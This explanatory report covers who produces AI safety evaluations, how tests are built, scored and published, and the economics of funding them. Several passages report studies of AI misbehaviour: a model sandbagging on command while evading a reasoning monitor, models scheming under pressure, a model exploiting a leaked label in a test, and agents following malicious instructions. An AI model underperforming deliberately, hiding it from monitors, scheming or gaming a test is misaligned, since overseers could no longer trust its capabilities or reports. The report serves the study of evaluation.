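# Who produces AI safety evaluations, and how publication affects their value

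## What is an AI safety evaluation, and which parts of it can be published?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. The systems are mostly large language models, the general-purpose programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which people build by giving a model tools and letting it act over many steps. A model's developer, the company that trains it, normally tests it before release and reports some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Government institutes, nonprofits, private firms and academics also run tests.

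Testing matters this much because a model's abilities come from training rather than being written in line by line, so the developer learns what the model can do by trying it on tasks. The results then inform decisions. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step, so it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind that conclusion and dozens of other tests.

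### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model can do something harmful. For instance, OpenAI gave Astra 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measured how far it got towards running its own code on the target. Astra got the maximum score, though OpenAI suspects that training data about old flaws helped.

Tests of behaviour, which some evaluators call propensity or alignment tests, measure what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards harm. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often it was flagged for serious misbehaviour, such as exceeding its permissions. Astra was flagged about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

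Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes one in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The testers sent GPT-5.6 Sol a mixture of harmless and high-risk biology questions. The model answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best systems.

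A refusal to explain something hazardous is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the evaluator wants to measure. For capability tests, evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse.

### One test, from the threat to the system card

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, a simple example of a safety evaluation, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. It addresses the threat that a model might give a novice real help in creating a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge such as knowing from experience why a procedure has failed. Evaluators must assume that a model that can fix a protocol could also help a terrorist, because the test scores can't be used to verify that link. They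 accept such proxies because testing the threat directly would be dangerous.

OpenAI created the test items by asking scientists with PhDs to transcribe protocols they had personally used, and to alter several steps of any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions by introducing an error, such as a badly performed homogenisation, and describing the failed outcome. The model has to find and correct the error. After independent experts reviewed the material, the set had 52 protocols and 156 questions. The procedures are not available online, which makes it less likely that a model's training data includes test material, a problem called contamination.

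The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also uses methods other than prompting. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists adjusting the settings that make output more or less predictable, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and scaffolding, which means wrapping the model in software that supplies tools or queries it repeatedly. These methods cost money, and the amount spent affects the result. The institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported.

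Elicitation can also push a score too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from ten governments (counting the European Union), therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests a handful for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run. This split would leave a small expert-written test with few questions for the final score, between 31 and 47 if the test has 156.

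Then somebody has to mark the answers. Short written answers need a human expert or, more often now, another language model that follows a marking scheme. Evaluators should check the model's marks against human ones. Refusals complicate the marking. Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench before any adjustment for refusals, and 63.46% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct as a precaution.

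Neither figure means much without a baseline. OpenAI had 12 other PhD experts take the test and set its threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Astra's lead seems too large to be sampling error, since with 156 questions the margin around 48% is roughly eight points either way (somewhat more if answers to questions about the same protocol tend to be right or wrong together). The threshold is less certain, because the 80th percentile of a dozen people lies near the third-best score, and one or two different recruits could have moved it.

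The system card covers all this in a few lines, which give the threshold, the two scores, and a note that OpenAI may retire the test because it is close to saturation, the point where scores no longer distinguish between good models. Astra passed the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests of this kind. OpenAI treats the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

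### What a score can establish

A success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, unless the test was contaminated or the marking was faulty, but a failure shows only that these evaluators did not get the model to do it with the effort they made. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound. This applies even to the score that counts refusals as correct, because better prompting or longer runs could turn wrong answers into right ones.

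A low score can also be misleading because the model underperformed deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but OpenAI concedes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

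Behaviour and safeguard results also depend on the set-up, so a single reported number reflects the arrangement the developer chose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models used directly with the same models in a "map-reduce" arrangement, where software splits a job among several calls to the model and merges the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, the share of safe answers fell by 1 to 38 percentage points under map-reduce, depending on the model.

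For such reasons, the UK institute judged in *Early lessons* that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It wrote that before it changed its name in 2025, and the methods have improved since. Still, OpenAI added a similar warning to its card in September 2026, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Even a sound test leaves out much of what determines real-world harm, including who uses the model and what other obstacles they face. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's own survey of test results describes performance in controlled tests and does not assess real-world risk.

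### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has several parts, and whoever holds them can publish some and keep the rest. For example, OpenAI's card describes how TroubleshootingBench was created and reports Astra's score on it, but includes none of the 156 questions.

Evaluators guard the test items and their answers most closely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises withholding items that contain hazardous knowledge or might end up in training data. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and validated the set, perhaps with invented examples. Developers seem to do this poorly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting framework called STREAM and found that the weak spots in every report included sample test material and detailed elicitation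 conditions.

An evaluation's method and code, which include the procedure, the scoring rules and the software that runs it, can be published separately from the test items. When they are public, outsiders can fix them. For example, OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws in browser engines, could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause. OpenAI wrote an improved version and told the maintainer.

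Scores are the part most likely to be published, often without the details needed to interpret or reproduce them. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results from AI tests, not only safety tests, and found that 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting that another tester would need to reproduce them.

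Transcripts record what the model received, wrote and did, and they can reveal faults that a score doesn't show. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate molecules bind to a target, without being told that exactly one does. OpenAI read transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a software label containing "single_true". The company has now retired the test. But publishing transcripts in full also publishes the test questions, and sometimes hazardous answers.

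The last part is the conditions under which the evaluator worked, including which version of the model it tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and who paid. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard document for this information, separate from the description of the model. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes much of it. OpenAI disabled its biological content filters for the testers and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Time can also limit what an evaluator covers. The UK institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning but did not manage to complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, as OpenAI's card notes.

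### Publishing a test and publishing its results

An evaluation's methods and results can be published separately. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK body was then called, kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, but aimed to publish a selection of the results. Conversely, a developer can run any public test and keep the score private.

Publishing an evaluation's results also has different effects from publishing the test itself. Published results inform people about a particular model, and customers, rivals and regulators can cite them for or against its developer. If the test is published, anyone can rerun it, look for mistakes in it and apply it to the next model, but any developer can also train on it. People who call for more transparency in AI testing might want either kind of publication, and the two can conflict. Releasing the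 questions makes current scores easier to check, but later scores become harder to trust because models may have been trained on those questions.

Economists' distinction between private, club and public goods is useful here. When one person uses a private good, less is left for others, and its owner can exclude people. Expert testing time is a private good. The UK institute said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, and its staff can't spend the same week on two models. Many people can share a club good, but its holders can exclude outsiders. ISED suggests treating methods for breaking a model's safeguards this way, sharing them only with the developer or trusted government institutes. When one person uses a public good, no less is left for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. Openly released testing software comes close to being a public good, such as the parts of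 its research tools that the AI Security Institute released in June 2026.

One evaluation can use scarce staff time and produce both a confidential annex for a few governments and a public table of scores.

### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. TroubleshootingBench is an example, even though outside scientists took part, because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what to report. In commissioned testing, an outside organisation tests the model at the developer's request and on agreed terms. In fully independent testing, the outsider chooses the questions and methods, takes no money from the developer and needs nobody's permission to publish.

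Much real work falls between these. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes outside assessors who check a developer's own tests, others who choose their own methods, and others who mainly add expertise or staff to the developer's effort. All of them count as third parties, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that some third-party evaluators receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. But a tester with no ties to the developer may have access only to the public version of the model, with its safeguards in place, and so may be poorly placed to elicit its full capabilities.

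Different parties seldom publish results from the same test on the same model, which makes it harder to judge how much the tester's identity matters. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different test settings could account for much of that disagreement, but this is hard to check because settings are missing from the published results.

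## Who produces safety evaluations today?

Developers produce most of the evaluations in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public cards to the organisation behind it, and 68% of the 519 it mapped were internal. The other 166 or so came from outsiders, slightly more than two per card. Few outside organisations do this work, the same ones appear in different developers' cards, and much of their money comes from a small set of funders.

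The 68% is a share of the testing that developers cite, not of all testing. Developers can run tests without mentioning them, and if this happens often, the true internal share is higher. Academics mostly test a model once it is on sale, too late for its card to cite them, and counting their work would lower the share. It's hard to guess which omission is larger. The count also gives a quick multiple-choice test the same weight as weeks of expert probing.

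Some evaluations are hard to classify as internal or external. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a score on SEC-bench Pro, a public test that outsiders wrote and maintain. OpenAI ran the test on its own model, so the evaluation could count as either, depending on whether one goes by who ran the test or who wrote it. The share of testing that is "internal" therefore depends partly on the definition, and writing a test should be considered separately from running it.

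### Developers

Developers test a model mainly to decide whether they can release it, and with what protections. Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires, and they use tests to determine whether a model has reached one of those levels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic used long virology tasks to test whether the model could help someone with little expertise through the main steps of creating a biological threat. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a nonprofit's grading of AI companies, notes that Anthropic developed these tasks with SecureBio and ran its final rounds of testing on the version it released. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor anyone outside it had tested for chemical risks.

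The developer is usually best equipped to find a dangerous capability in its model, because outsiders rarely have comparable access. The developer has the model first, can remove its safeguards, and can watch how its own staff use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems.

But the developer also decides what to leave out. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside parties supplied only 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

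Developers don't always promise much outside checking in their safety frameworks, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on having third parties replicate its safeguard tests. That developer's framework mentions external experts only as a supplement to the internal teams, and it doesn't describe the experts' methods or the expertise they need.

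### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. They tested models already on the market, and each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), made up facts, or schemed (pursued a goal while hiding it from the people in charge).

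Both companies' models had weaknesses. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. It found some sycophancy in all the models from both companies except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up facts, while OpenAI's models declined less often but made up more.

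That last result shows how much influence the person who writes the scoring rule has. The Claude models look better if the rule penalizes wrong answers more than refusals, and worse if it counts refusals as failures. A chatbot's owner could sincerely argue for either rule, and each company has a commercial reason to prefer one of them.

The exercise had other limits. Anthropic had developed its tests on its own models and warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Both companies tested only released models, so the findings came too late to affect a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 about three weeks before publication, so some of the results were already out of date.

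A rival company has the skill and computing power to evaluate another company's models, and it doesn't depend on that company's fees. Its obvious bias is towards finding fault. When two companies evaluate each other, though, each can embarrass the other, which might lead both to soften their criticism. Neither bias stands out in what the two companies published, but one exercise with voluntary participants can't rule out either.

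### Government institutes

Government institutes test models so that officials don't depend entirely on developers to learn about the risks. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building its team since November 2023 and describes it as one of the largest of its kind in the world. The institute has reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it early access to some models. It shares its findings with them and the government, and publishes a selection.

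Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It has tested American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has published evaluations of Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. CAISI is charged with advancing American interests, so it is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products, but anyone who doubts this result can download the model and try to repeat the test.

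Some institutes do little testing of their own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Japan set up its institute to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and create standards. Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the institute's publications include guidance for other evaluators.

The institutes also test together through the international network that issued the guidance on splitting test questions. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out what each of the ten members did in the network's three published exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, the second covered languages and cyberattacks in February 2025, and the third covered agents in July 2025. They found no later exercises.

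Singapore did most of the work that determined the results of the language tests. It ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people labelling the answers, built the tool that calculated the scores, and led the analysis. Singapore and the UK then led the tests of agents. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, ran some in the third. The United States took part in only the first two.

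Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no record of running a model in any of the exercises. Canada translated and labelled test material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Since Canada is a rich country, lack of money can't fully explain who runs the models. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents don't show whether Canada chose its role.

### Nonprofits and firms

Few organisations outside government evaluate AI safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, adds that anyone with enough expertise to do the work has probably crossed paths with people at the AI companies. The shortage of experts therefore makes independent evaluators even harder to find.

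Most of the specialists focus on one kind of risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies how much a model can do on its own. Its best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. METR tests some models before release and publishes reports.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming. In December 2024 it gave six models a goal and put them in situations where deception would help achieve it. Five of them schemed in at least one situation. The experiment showed that models could scheme when strongly pushed, but it didn't measure how often they would in ordinary use. Irregular, a security firm, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

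Some organisations produce methods and tools more than assessments of particular models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI, studies whether safeguards would work against a model trying to get around them. Transluce makes software for searching large numbers of agent transcripts. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

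The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit whole companies rather than test single models. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage and 47 co-authors wrote AVERI's founding framework, which set out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide.

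Other nonprofits use existing evidence to grade companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes six survey questions for companies about outside testing before release. An index like this makes companies easy to compare, but it depends on what they have disclosed and what others have tested.

Commercial evaluation firms have two kinds of customer, the companies that develop general-purpose models and the far more numerous companies that use them (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A bank that wants to offer a model to its customers needs to know how the model behaves in that job, with the bank's data and staff. The bank can hire someone to test this, but it rarely has the information from the developer that a thorough test would need.

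Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Vals AI both publish rankings of models based partly on questions they keep private. Vals AI focuses on professional work such as law and finance, so its rankings measure usefulness more than danger. Scale AI announced in February 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator.

Large consultancies are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership that gives Accenture evaluators employee-like access inside the company. Accenture had agreed in January to buy Faculty, a London AI firm that had tested models for the UK institute. A consultancy of this size can hire and train people faster than a nonprofit, which matters in a field of a few dozen organisations. It is less clear whether Accenture will publish as much as the existing evaluators, several of which put their full reports on their own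 websites, according to NPR.

### Academics and MLCommons

Academics write many tests and usually publish everything, including the questions, code and scores. They also cover subjects that developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources for evidence on bias, fairness, privacy, environmental costs and labour. It found that developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on subjects such as environmental impact. Some of these subjects fall outside this report's definition of safety evaluation, but the findings suggest that developers test most thoroughly where their own frameworks require it.

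Outside researchers who need no contract can also work quickly. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that policy debates focus too much on pre-release testing by developers or people they hire, and overlook the many researchers who could examine a product once it is public. It cites a recent study in which outside researchers tested whether LinkedIn's system for ranking job candidates was biased by gender or race.

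Adan and colleagues studied five African projects that test models' abilities, some run by university researchers and others by small companies and volunteer communities. One of them, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages. None of the five documents any access to models before release or to the inner workings of commercial models, so their results come too late to inform the developer's decision to release.

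Paying for computing is also a problem. IrokoBench, one of the five projects, combined computing credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. None of the five projects reports having secured computing for later work. If nobody reruns a test on newer models, its results soon cover only models that few people still use. A government institute can test each new model in turn, but doctoral students tend to move on to other work after publishing.

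Safety evaluations also vary in quality. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of academic safety tests, concludes that the tests would be more valid if their creators used established risk management methods, were clear about what can't be measured, and reported results as probabilities. It includes a checklist for building new tests.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, falls between a university group and a testing firm. Its AILuminate test sends chatbots prompts from a dozen categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades how safely they respond. MLCommons runs the official test itself and, as MINT notes, keeps sets of prompts in reserve to replace the ones in use. Buyers can use the grades to compare products from different companies. The consortium grades some of its own members' products, so the arrangement relies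 on keeping the people who choose the prompts separate from those who want good grades.

### Who writes a test, and who runs it

Any of these organisations can write a test for another to run. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford policy paper, distinguishes four arrangements for writing a test: a government writes it, a government works with a contractor, an outside organisation writes it with a grant, or the AI developer writes it. The paper acknowledges that developing a test and conducting it can overlap. A test's author usually has to try it on several models to find out whether it works.

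The research organisation Epoch AI both builds tests for other organisations and runs evaluations itself. It developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI, and in 2026 used it to evaluate a system from Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals. It has also built a software engineering test for METR. Mathematics isn't a safety subject, but roles also overlap in safety testing. For example, SecureBio helped write the virology tasks that Anthropic ran.

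Writing a test's tasks gives an evaluator limited influence over the result. Kenya was one of only two members outside the lead group to write new tasks for the network's tests of agents. Its tasks covered fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into an international test. But according to the published reports, the lead ran Kenya's tasks, using scoring tools and a method of analysis that Kenya hadn't chosen.

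Adan and colleagues distinguish the "content authority" that Kenya had from "framework authority", the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. They separate both from control of the computing, funding and model access that a test needs. In the twelve African projects they examined, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control those resources achieved only partial independence at most. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, and twelve cases are too few for statistics.

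Involving the people who wrote the questions in the scoring could also help catch marking errors. In the tests of agents, automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute was a member. Kenya's institute had translated and labelled the Kiswahili material, so its staff were the most likely to notice marking errors in that language, but they didn't control the marking tool. The records don't show that this division of labour caused the errors.

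### Shared tools

Software makes it easier to separate the two jobs. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations. A task in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions, usually with target answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result by a fixed rule or by asking another model.

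Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can reuse some and replace others. If a university group publishes a test of hacking skill in Inspect, a government institute can keep the questions and the scorer but write a solver that gives the model better tools, to find out whether the original test understated the danger. The institute can also run the whole task on next year's model by changing the model's name. Inspect logs each run, so a colleague can check what the model did. Apollo Research adopted Inspect in 2024, and METR has since moved to it from its own software.

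Sharing results takes additional work because different tools store them differently. The same model may be listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The EvalEval Coalition, a research group of about 400 members, has created a common format for results. Reuel and colleagues describe converters that translate output from Inspect and two other tools, HELM and lm-eval-harness. The charity Founders Pledge, which gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of results, says that CAISI has adopted the format.

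A drawback of shared tools is that two evaluators who use the same faulty scorer will get the same wrong result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Access to models also remains a problem. A researcher in Nairobi can install Inspect for free in a few minutes and run a published task on any model that is on sale, but still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased one.

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each kind of producer.

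| Producer | Main customer | Usual access to the model | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own managers, who decide on release | Full, including unreleased versions and versions without safeguards | System cards with selected scores |
| Government institutes | Their governments, and developers who want advice | Early access by voluntary agreement; public access to downloadable models | Confidential findings, selected public reports, free software |
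| Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio | Developers, governments and the public | Early access for some models, on terms agreed with the developer | Reports, often in full; test methods and tools |
| Commercial firms | Developers, and companies that use AI | Ranges from public access to employee-like access | Private reports to clients, public rankings |
| Academics | Other researchers and the public | Mostly public access after release | Papers, questions and code |
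| MLCommons | Companies that sell or buy AI products | Ability to send prompts to the product | Grades, with some prompts held back |

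## Would a market produce enough safety evaluations, and who should fill the gap?

Developers, customers and governments already pay for safety evaluations, but this market probably supplies too few, because a good test also benefits many people who didn't pay for it. Economists call this a public-goods problem, and the usual remedy is for a government to fund or produce the missing evaluations.

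### The public-goods argument

The argument rests on three premises. A safety test costs a lot to write but very little to copy. It benefits many who didn't pay for it, including rival developers, businesses that use AI models and people who have never used one. No single buyer can collect enough of the benefits to cover the cost. If all three are true, every potential buyer may decline to pay for a test even if its total benefits would far exceed its cost.

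Economists have an exact condition for when a public good is worth producing. Let b₁, b₂, … bₙ be what the test is worth to each of n people or organisations, and let C be its cost. The test is worth producing when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C.

The condition adds up everyone's benefits because everyone can use the same test at once. A buyer acting alone pays only if its own b exceeds C. The market fails when the sum is larger than C but each b is smaller.

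Suppose a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen would cost $5 million to build and is worth the following amounts (all invented).

| Who benefits | Worth to them ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.5 |
| Developer B | 1.0 |
| Developer C | 0.5 |
| Developer D | 0.5 |
| Businesses that use models | 0.5 |
| The general public | 5.0 |
| Total | 9.0 |

Society would gain $4 million from the test, but Developer A would spend $5 million to get $1.5 million, and the other developers would do even worse. The four developers together would gain only $3.5 million, so a consortium wouldn't build it either. The public would gain enough to cover the cost, but if that gain is spread across a million people at $5 each, they have no practical way to commission the test together.

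Suppose the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity doubles what the test is worth to each developer. Their combined benefits are then $7 million, more than the $5 million cost, so a consortium makes sense. But Developer C can reason that the other three gain $6 million between them and might pay for the test without its help. If B, C and D all try to free ride in this way, A would have to pay the full $5 million for a $3 million benefit, so nobody builds the test.

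The conclusion depends most on the $5 million benefit to the public, which is also the hardest figure to defend. It would be about right if the test cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. If the true reduction is one in a hundred thousand, the public's benefit falls to $0.5 million, the original total falls to $4.5 million, and the test isn't worth building. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so although the argument shows that a market can leave a gap, it can't be used to estimate the size of the gap for any real test.

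A market can also underinvest in the tests it does produce. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a producer that chooses how much to invest in a test's validity, meaning how well its scores reflect what models can do. The best investment for society maximises V − C, the value of that validity to everyone minus its cost. The producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV − C and invests less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending I million dollars creates 4√I million dollars of value. The best amount for society is $4 million, where the last dollar spent adds one dollar of value. A producer that captures half the value spends only $1 million. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that α is less than one, so the model makes the argument more precise but adds no evidence for it.

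Esposito and Zhang offer some evidence that good tests are getting more expensive. A question distinguishes between the best models only if it is near the limit of what they can do, and as that limit rises, fewer experts can write such questions. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, people typically earned more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for profession, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These are wages on one company's platform, not test prices, but they fit the claim that the necessary expertise is scarce.

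### How well the premises hold

Anyone can copy a test's questions for free, but someone still has to pay to run the test on each new model, with the skilled prompting and expert marking that make the result informative. The premise about cheap copying therefore holds only for the test itself, and a free test lowers the cost of an evaluation without removing it.

Developers also gain more from testing than the simplest version of the argument allows, because a model that embarrasses its customers loses sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company sells access to a model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model's supplier doesn't bear that harm directly, but it can charge more for a safer model,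 so it still has a reason to invest in safety.

In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value it creates. Its work makes the AI model safer for every agency, while an agency's own work helps only itself, so the public-goods problem appears even inside an ordinary supply chain. However, Tsoy studies spending on safety training, and the incentive to test may differ. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

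Companies have the least incentive to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images may not be customers of the company whose model made them. Most victims of an engineered pandemic wouldn't be customers either, and no company could pay the damages. Competition further weakens the incentive, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

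The developer's share of an evaluation's total benefit varies widely by risk. It may be most of the benefit for a chatbot that misquotes refund policies, and almost none for one that helps someone make a pathogen. Developers have mixed incentives to test for flattery. Business customers want accurate answers and have reason to pay for such a test, but some people like a chatbot that agrees with them, and a developer that tracks how often they return may conclude that flattery is profitable.

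Private incentives can also produce the wrong tests. A developer gains more from a test that makes its model look good than from an equally expensive one that exposes a weakness. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too few independent tests and too many that make their producers look good. Developers can get this result without falsifying scores, simply by choosing which abilities to test.

A developer can refuse access to its model, and the owner of a test can keep the questions private and charge for each use. Charging helps with the funding problem, because an owner who can turn away people who don't pay can recover the cost of writing the test. But it also wastes some of the test's value, because a university group that can't afford the fee could have used the test without leaving less for anyone else.

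Finally, a published test is not fully non-rival. People can read its scores or check its method without reducing its value, but it loses value when developers train on its questions. In this respect it resembles the common goods that *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, distinguishes from private, club and public goods. Common goods, such as fish in the ocean, are open to everyone but can be used up.

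Keeping the questions private slows this down, though it might not always make scores more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and 51 customer groups. When the simulated evaluator withheld its questions and how it weighted them, the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

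### Private, club or public supply

The best arrangement depends on who benefits and whether the test has to stay closed. Private supply works when the buyer gets most of the benefit, as when a bank hires someone to test a chatbot for its own customers. In such cases, taxpayers have little reason to help.

Club supply suits tests that mainly benefit a few identifiable organisations. In the example with doubled benefits, the four developers could sign a contract to split the $5 million cost and deny the test to any company that refused to join. Insurance could also create such a club. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. If a law made developers insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, it would in effect force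 them into a joint venture on safety research, and none of them could free ride. But a club of developers will still ignore benefits to the public, so it would not build the test in the original example, where the developers gain only $3.5 million.

The case for public money is strongest when most of the benefit goes to people outside the market, as with the pathogen test. A government can fund an evaluation and publish the results while keeping the questions private. For example, in July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, announced a platform that grades models on data it supplies only for that purpose (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

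### AI safety as a global public good

Countries can free ride on each other much as companies do. If the UK's AI Security Institute finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, users in Brazil are safer even though Brazil paid nothing. Blomquist and colleagues argue that governments may therefore invest too little in AI safety. A government may also spend less on safety for fear that its rivals will put their money into military or economic advantage instead.

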